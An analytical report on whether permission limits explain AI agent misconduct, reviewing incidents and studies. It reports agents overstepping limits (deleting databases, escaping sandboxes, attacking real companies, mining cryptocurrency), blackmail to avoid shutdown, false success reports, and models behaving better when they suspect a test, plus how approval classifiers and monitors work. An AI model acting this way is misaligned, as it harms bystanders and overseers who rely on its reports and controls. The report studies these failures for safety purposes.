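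The deletion and the false reports should be considered separately. The deletion may well have been a mistake, if the agent believed it was performing maintenance or working on another database. The false reports have at least two possible explanations. The agent might have had the result of the deletion in its record and written a success report anyway. Or the result might have dropped out of the record, or never entered it, and the model made up a plausible one.

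An investigator could examine the input the model had received when it wrote each report. If the input included the deletion, the investigator could replay the situation many times and count how often the model's reports denied the deletion. Frequent denials would be good evidence of a disposition to conceal failures, and the model would need different training. If the input didn't include the deletion, better software around the model might be enough. OWASP's accounts don't contain the evidence needed to decide between these explanations, so "concealment" better describes how the reports looked to people than what produced them.

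### "Not a Terminator Movie"

One of Sotiropoulos's slides from January 2026 is headed "'Deceptive' Behaviours not a Terminator Movie". It links such behaviour to optimisation and cites an OpenAI paper on hallucinations, which it summarises as finding that an emphasis on supplying answers amplifies them. The quotation marks around "deceptive" suggest that Sotiropoulos doesn't want the audience to imagine a machine with human malice.

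The explanation is plausible for some false reports. A student who loses nothing for a wrong answer will guess rather than leave a blank. Similarly, a model rewarded in training for producing answers may report test results it doesn't have, even without a plan to deceive anyone.

Alignment researchers can accept all of this, because their argument does not depend on malice. Optimising too hard for the wrong measure is one of the standard explanations of misalignment. If the slide is right about the cause, the problem comes partly from how developers trained the model, and an application builder cannot fix that part by removing a tool.

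The comparison with hallucination also blurs a distinction that OWASP needs. Better information might stop a model from guessing because training rewarded answers, but it would not stop a model that already has the right information and hides it because an honest report would count as failure. OWASP separated these cases when it wrote in T7 that misaligned behaviour is distinct from random error, but the January slide and OWASP's treatment of Replit conflate them again.

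## Whether agents overreach without excess permissions

If agents overreach because of the access developers grant them, overreach should disappear once access fits the task, and models with the same access should behave much alike. If the cause is the model's disposition, some models can be expected to do harm with only the access their job requires, while others with the same access behave differently.

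OWASP's defenders do not have to accept the first pair of predictions. They can say that the entry explains how damage becomes possible without predicting how often a particular model will cause it. They would then be committed only to the weaker prediction that narrower permissions would have prevented the harm in each case. People who think OWASP covers misalignment under other names expect that some incidents will call for better access controls and others for a different model.

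### Blackmail with ordinary access to email

In *Agentic Misalignment*, an Anthropic study published in June 2025, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues came close to testing the first prediction. They put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. Each model could read the company's messages and send its own, as the job required. In one scenario, the model read messages revealing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick hardly ever did.

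The models did this without any credential or tool left in place by mistake. An auditor using the OWASP entry could still object that nobody reviewed the outgoing messages, which might count as excessive autonomy. But most of those messages would have been routine, and the harm came from the content of one permitted email.

The study is weaker evidence about how often agents do such things. Its designers arranged the scenario so that blackmail was one of very few ways for the model to avoid replacement, and they knew of no case of it happening in a real deployment. The models also seem to have noticed that the scenario was artificial. When the designers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test.

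In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Gomez (2025) later reran the blackmail scenario with ten models and gave them a way to raise a concern that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Blackmail fell from 38.73% of runs to 1.21% on average, although the models had the same email access. Anthropic has since reported that newer Claude models no longer blackmail anyone in this test. Better training may explain this, but the scenario has been public since 2025, so newer models might also recognise it.

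### Several models in the same weakened sandboxes

A fairer way to compare models' dispositions is to give several models the same opportunity to overreach and see which take it. Anthropic does this with Siren, a test that O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Siren gives an agent a routine task in a sandbox that Anthropic has deliberately weakened, and places something that would help finish the task outside the sandbox.

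*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes Siren's 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The task description may include pressure to hurry or to search widely, but it never includes an instruction to leave the sandbox or permission to use what lies outside. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first to protect real systems. Anthropic also switches off its product safeguards, so the results reflect the models themselves.

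Siren distinguishes between a model reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable grounds to think this was allowed. Anthropic calls the last misaligned. Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, behaved this way in 25.8% of scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 12.7%. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the figure was between 0.6% and 1.6%. These newer models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

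Anthropic's release tests for Mythos 5.2 had already shown a similar drop, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. These figures are higher than Siren's, probably because they include any use of outside material, even when the model had some reason to think it was acceptable.

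The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to be meaningful. If each model faced about 1,700 scenarios, it would amount to three or four of them. The difference between 3.1% and 39% is meaningful. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 met the same flaws and the same bait, so the flaws cannot explain why Mythos 5 used what it found about 12 times as often. A lack of skill cannot explain Mythos 5.2's lower rate either, since Anthropic calls it its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. This is strong evidence against the prediction that models with equal access behave alike.

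The comparison does not show that access is unimportant. Every scenario contained a gap that a careful engineer would have closed, leaving Mythos 5 with nothing to take. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether overreach disappears when access fits the task.

#### What happens when someone states the rules

Many of agents' attempts to reach outside their sandbox may come from uncertainty about what is allowed. 杨 reports that Anthropic added a few lines to the agent's instructions, describing the sandbox and its limits and telling the agent to stop and report if it lacked a permission. Attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. The newest models then made such attempts in at most about 2% of scenarios.

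Anthropic then combined these instructions with a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox and with "auto mode", which checks each command against the user's intent before it runs. Misaligned use fell to zero for five models. For Mythos 5, it fell from a quarter of scenarios to 0.1%, with the same training and the same holes in the sandbox. This partly supports OWASP's approach, because auto mode is a check outside the model, much like the ones OWASP recommends against excessive autonomy. The written instructions support either side less clearly, because they changed only how clearly somebody had said what was authorised, not the access or the model.

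Anthropic warns that these results come from one test environment and are no substitute for repairing the sandbox. It is also testing its own products, and its figures make the newer ones look good.

#### How suspicion of a test weakens the comparison

Pogorelec also reports that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would score well on Siren but could still be dangerous once deployed.

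A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Let s be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, a its rate of misuse when it does, and b its rate when it does not. The rate that testers observe is

r = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose Mythos 5.2 is no better than Mythos 5, so b is 39%, and suspicion always prevents misuse, so a is zero. An observed rate of 3.1% then requires s to be about 92%. If suspicion reduces misuse only in the same proportion as it seemed to reduce blackmail by Claude Opus 4, from 55.1% to 6.5%, then even constant suspicion would lower the 39% only to about 4.6%. Suspicion could therefore explain most of the improvement, but only if it were present in nearly every scenario. The blackmail figures are a rough guide, since they come from an older model and compare runs that may have differed in other ways.

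Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than Opus 5.5 did, yet the two models misused outside material at almost the same rate. This is evidence against suspicion of a test as the main explanation, but only weak evidence, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. 杨 reports that Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models improved, though its researchers think training on respecting boundaries probably helped.

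### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that some of its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve hidden data, the "flag", from a practice target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

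Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised that judgement, having also found two forms of misalignment. These were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

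The incidents differed in how the models came to attack outsiders:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public repository for the programming language Python. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to open a security vendor's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
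- An unreleased research model lost its practice target when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target and broke into unrelated systems nearby, then stopped after recognising a company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

A security engineer can blame the open connection for all four incidents, and Anthropic agrees that none would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope. But the open connection does not explain why Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number when it needed one to register an account.

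#### What the replays showed

To find out what had influenced the models, Anthropic restarted the recorded runs from chosen points, changed a detail and watched what the model did next. The model's access stayed nearly the same, so these tests are some of the best evidence on whether agents overreach without excess permissions.

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic added evidence that they were real, just before the model committed to publishing the package, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It took the next step toward the attack in about 45% of runs with or without that evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of runs.

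The model could interpret the evidence correctly. Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the same outputs to be signs of a real system when shown them one at a time, without the history of the run. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled about 1% of them that way.

Reminding the model about scope worked well, but the effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task came immediately before its next step. It stopped in 55% when there was one step in between, and in 40% when there were three. Without a reminder it never stopped. This is a problem for anyone relying on a sentence at the top of the instructions to control a long-running agent. The runs studied here lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

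The research model that had stopped by itself was less cautious than it had seemed. In replays from the point where it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need more than 120 actions to have a better than even chance of having stopped. Anthropic notes that the chances may not be independent, in which case the model might have continued indefinitely.

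The same model behaved much better when Anthropic rewrote its instructions to let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then always gave up within four turns of its target disappearing. Opus 4.7 also attacked much less often when Anthropic inserted clues that nobody had authorised the attack. These models perhaps kept going because nobody had told them they could stop, rather than because they were trying to cause damage.

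The pattern in Mythos 5 is harder to excuse. It also doesn't fit the usual picture of power-seeking well, since Anthropic found no aim beyond the exercise, no coordination with other agents and no attempt to hide what had happened. The model looked for money and accounts because publishing the package required them.

#### The same trap with newer models

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise with a similar misconfiguration and no solution within the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. As with Siren, the models differed greatly when given the same opportunity.

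Here, believing that the environment is simulated has the opposite effect from the one in the blackmail study. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. A model has a reason to behave well if it suspects that someone is judging its conduct, but less reason if it thinks the victims are imaginary. Testers therefore can't correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested simply by assuming that it will behave worse in real use.

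Incidents this serious seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from its other evaluations and training runs, and reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other incident as severe. In separate monitoring of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions or long-running strategic deception, though an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside the sandbox.

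### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident, but it had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had also switched off the filters against cyber misuse, as testers normally do when measuring what a model can do.

Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes the institute's report on its 122 runs of a single security challenge. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) counts seven models in all and names OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol as the other one involved.

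The most serious case involved a software developer who had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the developer's project and used fake accounts to press for its approval, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer refused the code and the institute found no resulting harm.

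Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine bad runs among Mythos 5's 43, or 21%. That leaves one among the other six models' 79, or about 1%. If the ten bad runs fell at random among all 122, at least nine would land among Mythos 5's 43 about once in 3,000 tries. Picking out the worst of seven models after seeing the results makes such a coincidence somewhat more likely, but it would still be rare. The difference might reflect skill as well as restraint, since a weaker model may give up before it finds the option of involving an outsider.

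In October, the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which reports the results of replaying the scenario. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when it was told that the target was a real, unrelated person. When the institute asked it separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. This supports Carlsmith's reply to Thorstad that a system may understand what people want without acting on it.

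This seems to conflict with Anthropic's replays, in which telling Mythos 5 outright that the host was real did stop it from publishing its package by the original route. The scenarios differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that telling this model the truth about its victims is not a reliable way to stop it.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The later models' dispositions are therefore uncertain, but Mythos 5 acted against real people, so its poor conduct is not in doubt.

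### ROME and the mining of cryptocurrency

The case closest to Omohundro's prediction that systems will acquire resources involves ROME, an agent that a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training with reinforcement learning. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how a firewall flagged traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and activity typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder, but then matched the times of the alerts to its training records and concluded that the agent was responsible. ROME had opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted processors meant for training to mining, though no prompt had asked for either.

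The team describes this as an instrumental side effect of optimisation. That may be right, but the report covers the episode in only a few paragraphs, with no count of how often it happened and no transcripts that would let others check the explanation. Nothing in the report shows that the agent had a use for the money. It might have copied a pattern from text it had learned from while trying many commands during training. The episode shows that an agent can take resources without an attacker's prompting, but it doesn't show that the agent took them for later use.

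The firewall caught the traffic, which is how the team found out, and stricter limits on outside connections would have prevented some of it. But the agent needed processors for its training, so limiting access alone might not have stopped it from wasting them.

### Sorting the cases

In the table, "exceeding the grant" means using accounts, credentials or systems that nobody had given the agent. The last column shows only whether a tighter grant would have prevented the actual or simulated harm.

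| Case | Was the grant excessive? | Did the agent exceed it? | Would a tighter grant have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | Yes, the token covered the whole account | Yes, it took the token from an unrelated file | Yes |
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | Yes, by accident | Yes, it used a vendor's leaked credentials | Yes, by closing the connection |
| Anthropic's other three incidents | Yes, by accident | Yes, they entered outside systems | Yes, by closing the connection |
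| UK institute's test | Arguably, since testers opened the internet on purpose | Yes, it created fake accounts and targeted strangers | Yes, with narrower network access |
| Siren | Yes, by design | Sometimes, at rates that depend on the model | Yes, by repairing the sandbox |
| Blackmail study | No, unless sending email unreviewed counts | No | Only by having someone review its email |
| ROME | Probably, in its network access | Yes, it connected to an outside machine | In part |

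The Replit deletion belongs near PocketOS, although the agent's false reports would need a separate row. Another incident is hard to classify. Anthropic notes that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to give the models very little access, so whether their permissions were excessive depends on whether access through an unknown flaw in the sandbox counts as a permission.

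The last column supports the modest prediction of OWASP's defenders, but reported cases were likely to do so anyway. When an agent with narrow access tries something it shouldn't, it usually gets an error message, and nobody writes a report. Most known incidents involve access wide enough for something to go wrong, so they are weak evidence of how agents behave with narrower access. The blackmail study is the only case here that tests this directly, and it is artificial.

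The question in that column is also easy to answer "yes" in hindsight, because removing whatever ability an agent misused will always prevent the misuse. A "yes" means more if the agent could still have done its job without that ability. The security exercises meet this condition fairly well. The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default and, as iTnews reports, is adding finer network controls and live monitoring to future tests. The email agent meets it less easily. Someone could read every message before it went out, but the agent might then save the company little work.

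## Whether a task's necessary access can be set in advance

Whether the email agent in the blackmail study needed to send unreviewed messages depends on its job. OWASP's definition of excessive agency also depends on the job, because it counts a permission as excessive if the system does not need it for its intended operation. A developer therefore has to work out what the system needs before removing the rest. This is easy for some applications, but for a coding agent it may be impossible until the work is nearly done.

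### A product table and a broken build

In one of OWASP's examples, an agent uses a product database to recommend purchases. It needs to read the products table, but it does not need access to other tables or permission to add, change or delete records. A database administrator can grant read-only access to that table with one command before the agent first runs, and this access does not need to change with what customers ask. If the shop later wants recommendations based on past orders, someone has to grant access to another table, but that is a design change that people can review.

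Now suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "fix the build". A build turns source code into a working program, and it can fail for many reasons. A cautious developer might let the agent read the project's files, edit its source code and run its tests, but not use the network.

| Why the build fails | What the repair may need | Does the narrow grant allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| A typing error in the code | Editing one source file | Yes |
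| A missing package | Downloading it from a public registry | No |
| An expired credential for a private registry | A new credential, or the right to issue one | No |
| A full disk on the build server | Deleting files on that server | No |
| A change in another team's library | Reading, and perhaps editing, that team's code | No |

If these causes were equally likely, the narrow grant would be enough one time in five. A grant that covered all five would always be enough, but every run would include access that wasn't needed to fix the actual fault. Some of that access is dangerous. The agent at PocketOS also started with a credential problem, and it ended up deleting a storage volume.

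Even narrow access can allow a bad repair. An agent that can edit tests can make a failing build pass by weakening the test that fails. But sometimes the test is out of date and changing it is the right repair, which requires the same permission.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that an agent's work may reveal new subgoals that change the authority it needs, and that one set of permissions wide enough for every supported task will often exceed what any particular task requires.

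OWASP's baseline, the intended operation of the whole system, does not help much here. A coding agent is meant for developing software and will probably need everything in the table over a year, so little of its access is excessive by that standard. Most of the access is excessive for today's task, but nobody can say which part until the agent has found the fault.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that companies settled for giving people access by job role because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can compute the permissions when someone assigns the work. This is a good argument for tasks whose text specifies the work involved. But software can't determine from the instruction "fix the build" that a credential has expired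 and the agent will need access to replace it.

### When there is no single smallest grant

Even a complete description of a task may leave the developer to choose between sufficient grants of permissions, with no single smallest one. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) used Microsoft's and Google's tables of the operations each permission allows. Xu counted one grant as smaller than another only if it allowed only some of the operations the other allowed. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had no single smallest sufficient grant. The figure was 3.2% for tasks built from Google's resource groupings.

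Xu gives the example of reading a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One permission that is sufficient for this task allows 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. Another is read-only but allows 565 operations across 27 services. A company worried about damage would choose the read-only permission, while one worried about leaks might choose the first. An auditor could call either permission excessive by comparing it with the other.

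Xu generated the tasks from the companies' tables, so these rates do not measure how often real agents have the problem. The problem is also milder than the broken build, because a developer can see the options and pick one.

Developers can sometimes find out afterwards which permissions a task needed. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a test for the permissions that a project's rules request for a coding agent. The tester removes a permission and checks whether the agent can still complete the task and pass its functional tests. If it can, the permission was probably unnecessary. But when either of two permissions would suffice, removing them one at a time makes both look unnecessary, even though the agent needs one of them. The result also applies only to a task that someone has already specified well enough to test, and fixing the next broken build may require different permissions.

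### Shells and other open-ended tools

OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools where possible. If an application needs to write output to a file, the developer should build a tool that only writes files rather than use a shell, which can run any command. This advice is sensible for an application that writes one kind of report.

Coding agents, like human developers, depend on shells because a task such as fixing a build may involve a compiler, a package manager, a test runner and version control, each with dozens of options. Replacing the shell with a narrow tool for each program might not limit the agent's access, because a build runs whatever commands the project's build file contains. An agent that can edit this file and start the build can run almost any command, even if it wasn't given a shell.

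In practice, many users grant broad access in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

A developer can let an agent keep its shell and restrict what its commands can reach, but these restrictions are often coarse. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a secure way to run coding benchmarks in which the rules list the network addresses an agent may contact, although a task needs only particular operations at those addresses. An agent given access to a code-hosting site for a legitimate download could also look up a published solution to its task there.

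Restrictions also have drawbacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging least-privilege systems by their false denials and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much restrictions hindered 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks. Their strictest policy, modelled on common company rules, allowed only approved network destinations, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights.

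Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbade. These account for at most 7.9 points of any agent's loss, so the worst-affected agent, Claude Sonnet 5, must also have failed many tasks that still had a permitted solution. The additional failures mostly came from agents running out of time or finishing with a wrong answer, rather than stopping early.

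The agents learned of each restriction only through an ordinary error message, so a clear explanation of the policy might have recovered some of the loss. Davidovich and colleagues also applied one fixed policy to every task, and a policy written for each task should do better.

### Writing a policy for each task

Sapien, a system from Google, writes such policies automatically. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. A plain list of allowed tools would have to include the payment tool, which would let the agent pay anyone any amount. Sapien's policy makes the agent read the transaction history first, and then allows a payment only to a sender and for an amount that appear there.

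A language model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation. Its input excludes emails and web pages, so text planted there cannot influence the policy at this stage. Ordinary software then checks each action against the policy, sometimes using a model for rules about meaning, such as a rule that an email must faithfully summarise a document.

Tiffany and colleagues measured security by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent and checking whether the policy allowed any sequence of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. The result does not depend on how well the agent resists manipulation. They compared Sapien with a new list of allowed tools written for each task.

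| Benchmark | Attacks the tool list ruled out | Attacks Sapien ruled out | Tasks completed with Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 97 short tasks | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% | 1 to 5 fewer than with no policy |
| Toolathlon, 108 longer tasks | 32.4% | 64.6% | Within 4% of the rate with no policy |

The AgentDojo ranges cover four models, while the Toolathlon figures are for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Toolathlon, the attacks used tools that the task needed, which explains why the tool list did so badly. Of the attacks that got past Sapien there, 84% depended on the meaning of an action, which fixed rules cannot check. For example, a rule that allows an agent to write a report does not prevent it from writing a false one.

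These results show that developers can often fit access to a task much more closely than OWASP's examples suggest. But Sapien does not always set the access in advance. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, Sapien at first permits the agent only to read the list, and writes the rest of the policy once the agent has fetched it. This works because the user has said where to find the missing instructions, whereas an agent fixing a broken build has no such list to consult.

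Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a broad request, such as "handle my inbox", produces a broad policy. They also find it hard to constrain a tool that runs arbitrary code, because checking the code against the user's intention would require analysing the whole program. For Toolathlon, they withheld the general Python tool from every agent and made Sapien specify which terminal commands were allowed. "Fix the build" is a vague request that requires running code, so their figures provide little evidence of how Sapien would handle it.

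### Asking a person

Human approval, OWASP's remedy for excessive autonomy, seems to avoid the need to predict what access a task will require. For example, an agent starts with narrow access, finds that a credential has expired, and requests a new one. The developer then knows what the problem is and can decide whether to grant the request.

Requiring a person's approval works if the agent asks rarely and the person reads the requests. Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many routine requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Claude Code used to ask before running most commands, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of its requests. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

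Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. During each session, the text of one approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

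The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Still, one would expect fatigue to cause the decline during a session, and low stakes alone would not explain it.

People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejected plans may be matters of taste rather than safety, but the difference suggests that users give more attention to a few questions about the whole job than to many about single commands.

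OWASP's *Agentic AI* covers part of this problem as threat T10, Overwhelming Human in the Loop, in which an attacker exhausts reviewers with excessive requests, artificial time pressure or complicated decisions until they approve something harmful. Anthropic's testers grew less careful even without an attacker. OWASP's remedies include automating low-risk decisions and saving human attention for high-risk ones. This requires sorting risky requests from routine ones, which a fixed rule may not be able to do for an open-ended task.

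### A classifier in place of the person

Auto mode, the check that Anthropic used in its Siren tests, gives this sorting to another model. Edits inside the project and harmless actions such as reading files go ahead without review. A classifier, a model that labels each action as allowed or blocked, examines the rest. It makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version extended this to every plan.

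Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. One agent in Anthropic's incident log got a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials, much as the PocketOS agent did. OWASP's list of triggers for excessive agency has no equivalent to overeager behaviour.

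Anthropic uses "misaligned" here only for a model that pursues a goal of its own, and wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. Alignment researchers who also apply the term to unwanted means of pursuing a goal would call much overeager behaviour misaligned. Anthropic moved closer to that usage in September 2026, when it described the recklessness behind its models' break-ins as misalignment.

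The published error rates for auto mode depend heavily on the kind of action:

- It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, which it should have allowed.
- It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions.
- It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.
- It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers.

With only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. More data will not make these actions easier to judge, because the judgement depends on what the user meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may or may not mean to allow overwriting the code's shared history.

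Outside tests have the same difficulty. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) describes a test of auto mode using 128 prompts that were deliberately unclear about the target, the possible damage and the level of risk. With so little information, blocking a safe action may be the defensible choice, so it is hard to tell when a block should count as an error.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, this comparison and the experiment together are fairly good evidence that auto mode is safer than the way most people handle approval requests. Anthropic still recommends that people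 review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Maccherone's case for more agency

Larry Maccherone, who wants AI systems to repair their own security gaps, told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency — pointed at the right thing." He accepts OWASP's advice to contain the damage but expects companies to respond by adding gates and approval steps. He would rather they detect failures quickly.

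The approval figures support his complaint about gates. His alternative works well when people can undo a failure, as they usually can with a bad edit under version control, but badly when the first failure is disastrous. Deleting PocketOS's database and its backups took nine seconds, and with better feedback Crane would mainly have learned of the deletion sooner.

Containment does not require anyone to review an agent's behaviour in advance, so Maccherone's point that nobody can do this is not an objection to it. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth recommends giving a model credentials that give access only to what it needs, expire quickly and are easy to revoke. Pete Pickerill, a co-founder of the database company Liquibase, adds that someone should check an agent's work on live systems independently of the model.

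Hayes's phrase "strictly needs" raises the baseline problem again, but a developer can partly avoid it by starting from the losses the company cannot accept. Nobody can list everything that fixing a build might require, but it clearly should not require deleting the customer database. The developer can forbid that, or delay deletions as Railway now does, and leave the agent fairly free elsewhere. This approach contains the agent without applying least privilege. It protects against the worst outcomes if the conditions that any containment depends on are met, but preventing many smaller harms still depends on the agent's judgement.

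Having an agent "pointed at the right thing" also requires that somebody can point it reliably. A system that repairs its own security needs wide access, so it would do more damage with a mistaken or unwanted aim than the agent that recommends products would.

### Leaving the scope to a model

When nobody can specify in advance what access a task needs, a model has to judge which actions fall within the request. That model may be the agent itself, the model that writes a Sapien policy, or the classifier in auto mode. How well it judges depends on its training and on the access the developer configured.

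Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how agents make this judgement when no attacker is involved. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old-looking file that holds the only copy of some live credentials. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Three of the four products in their illustration deleted the credentials.

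Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired scenarios when the instructions stated what the user had authorised, but in 17.1% when Qu and colleagues removed that statement and changed nothing else. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but the person writing them has to foresee the boundary, and a vague request leaves it unspecified.

The software around the model mattered too. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had overeager rates of 0.2% to 4.5%, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the three more permissive products. This supports OWASP's concern with autonomy. But rates also differed by up to 15.9 percentage points between models in the same product, so permission settings were not the only factor.

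Everyday pressures may be a bigger problem than attacks. *DelegationBench* (2026) summarises another benchmark, in which agents overstepped their authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. Everyday pressures caused this more often than planted instructions did, and agents that checked with the user beforehand overstepped less.

Developers can train this judgement directly. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports training a model to finish tasks without using more authority than the tasks require. On kinds of task absent from its training, the model behaved safely in all 1,020 runs. The original model, given the same instruction to use the least privilege, did so in 689. The researchers had trained three versions and chosen the most stable, which safely completed 97.63% of a routine set of tasks, compared with about 86% for the other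 two.

A company that lets an agent fix its builds may therefore grant it reasonable access and still not know whether the agent will ask about an expired credential or look for another one. To find out, the company has to test the model, including with requests as vague as the ones its developers write.

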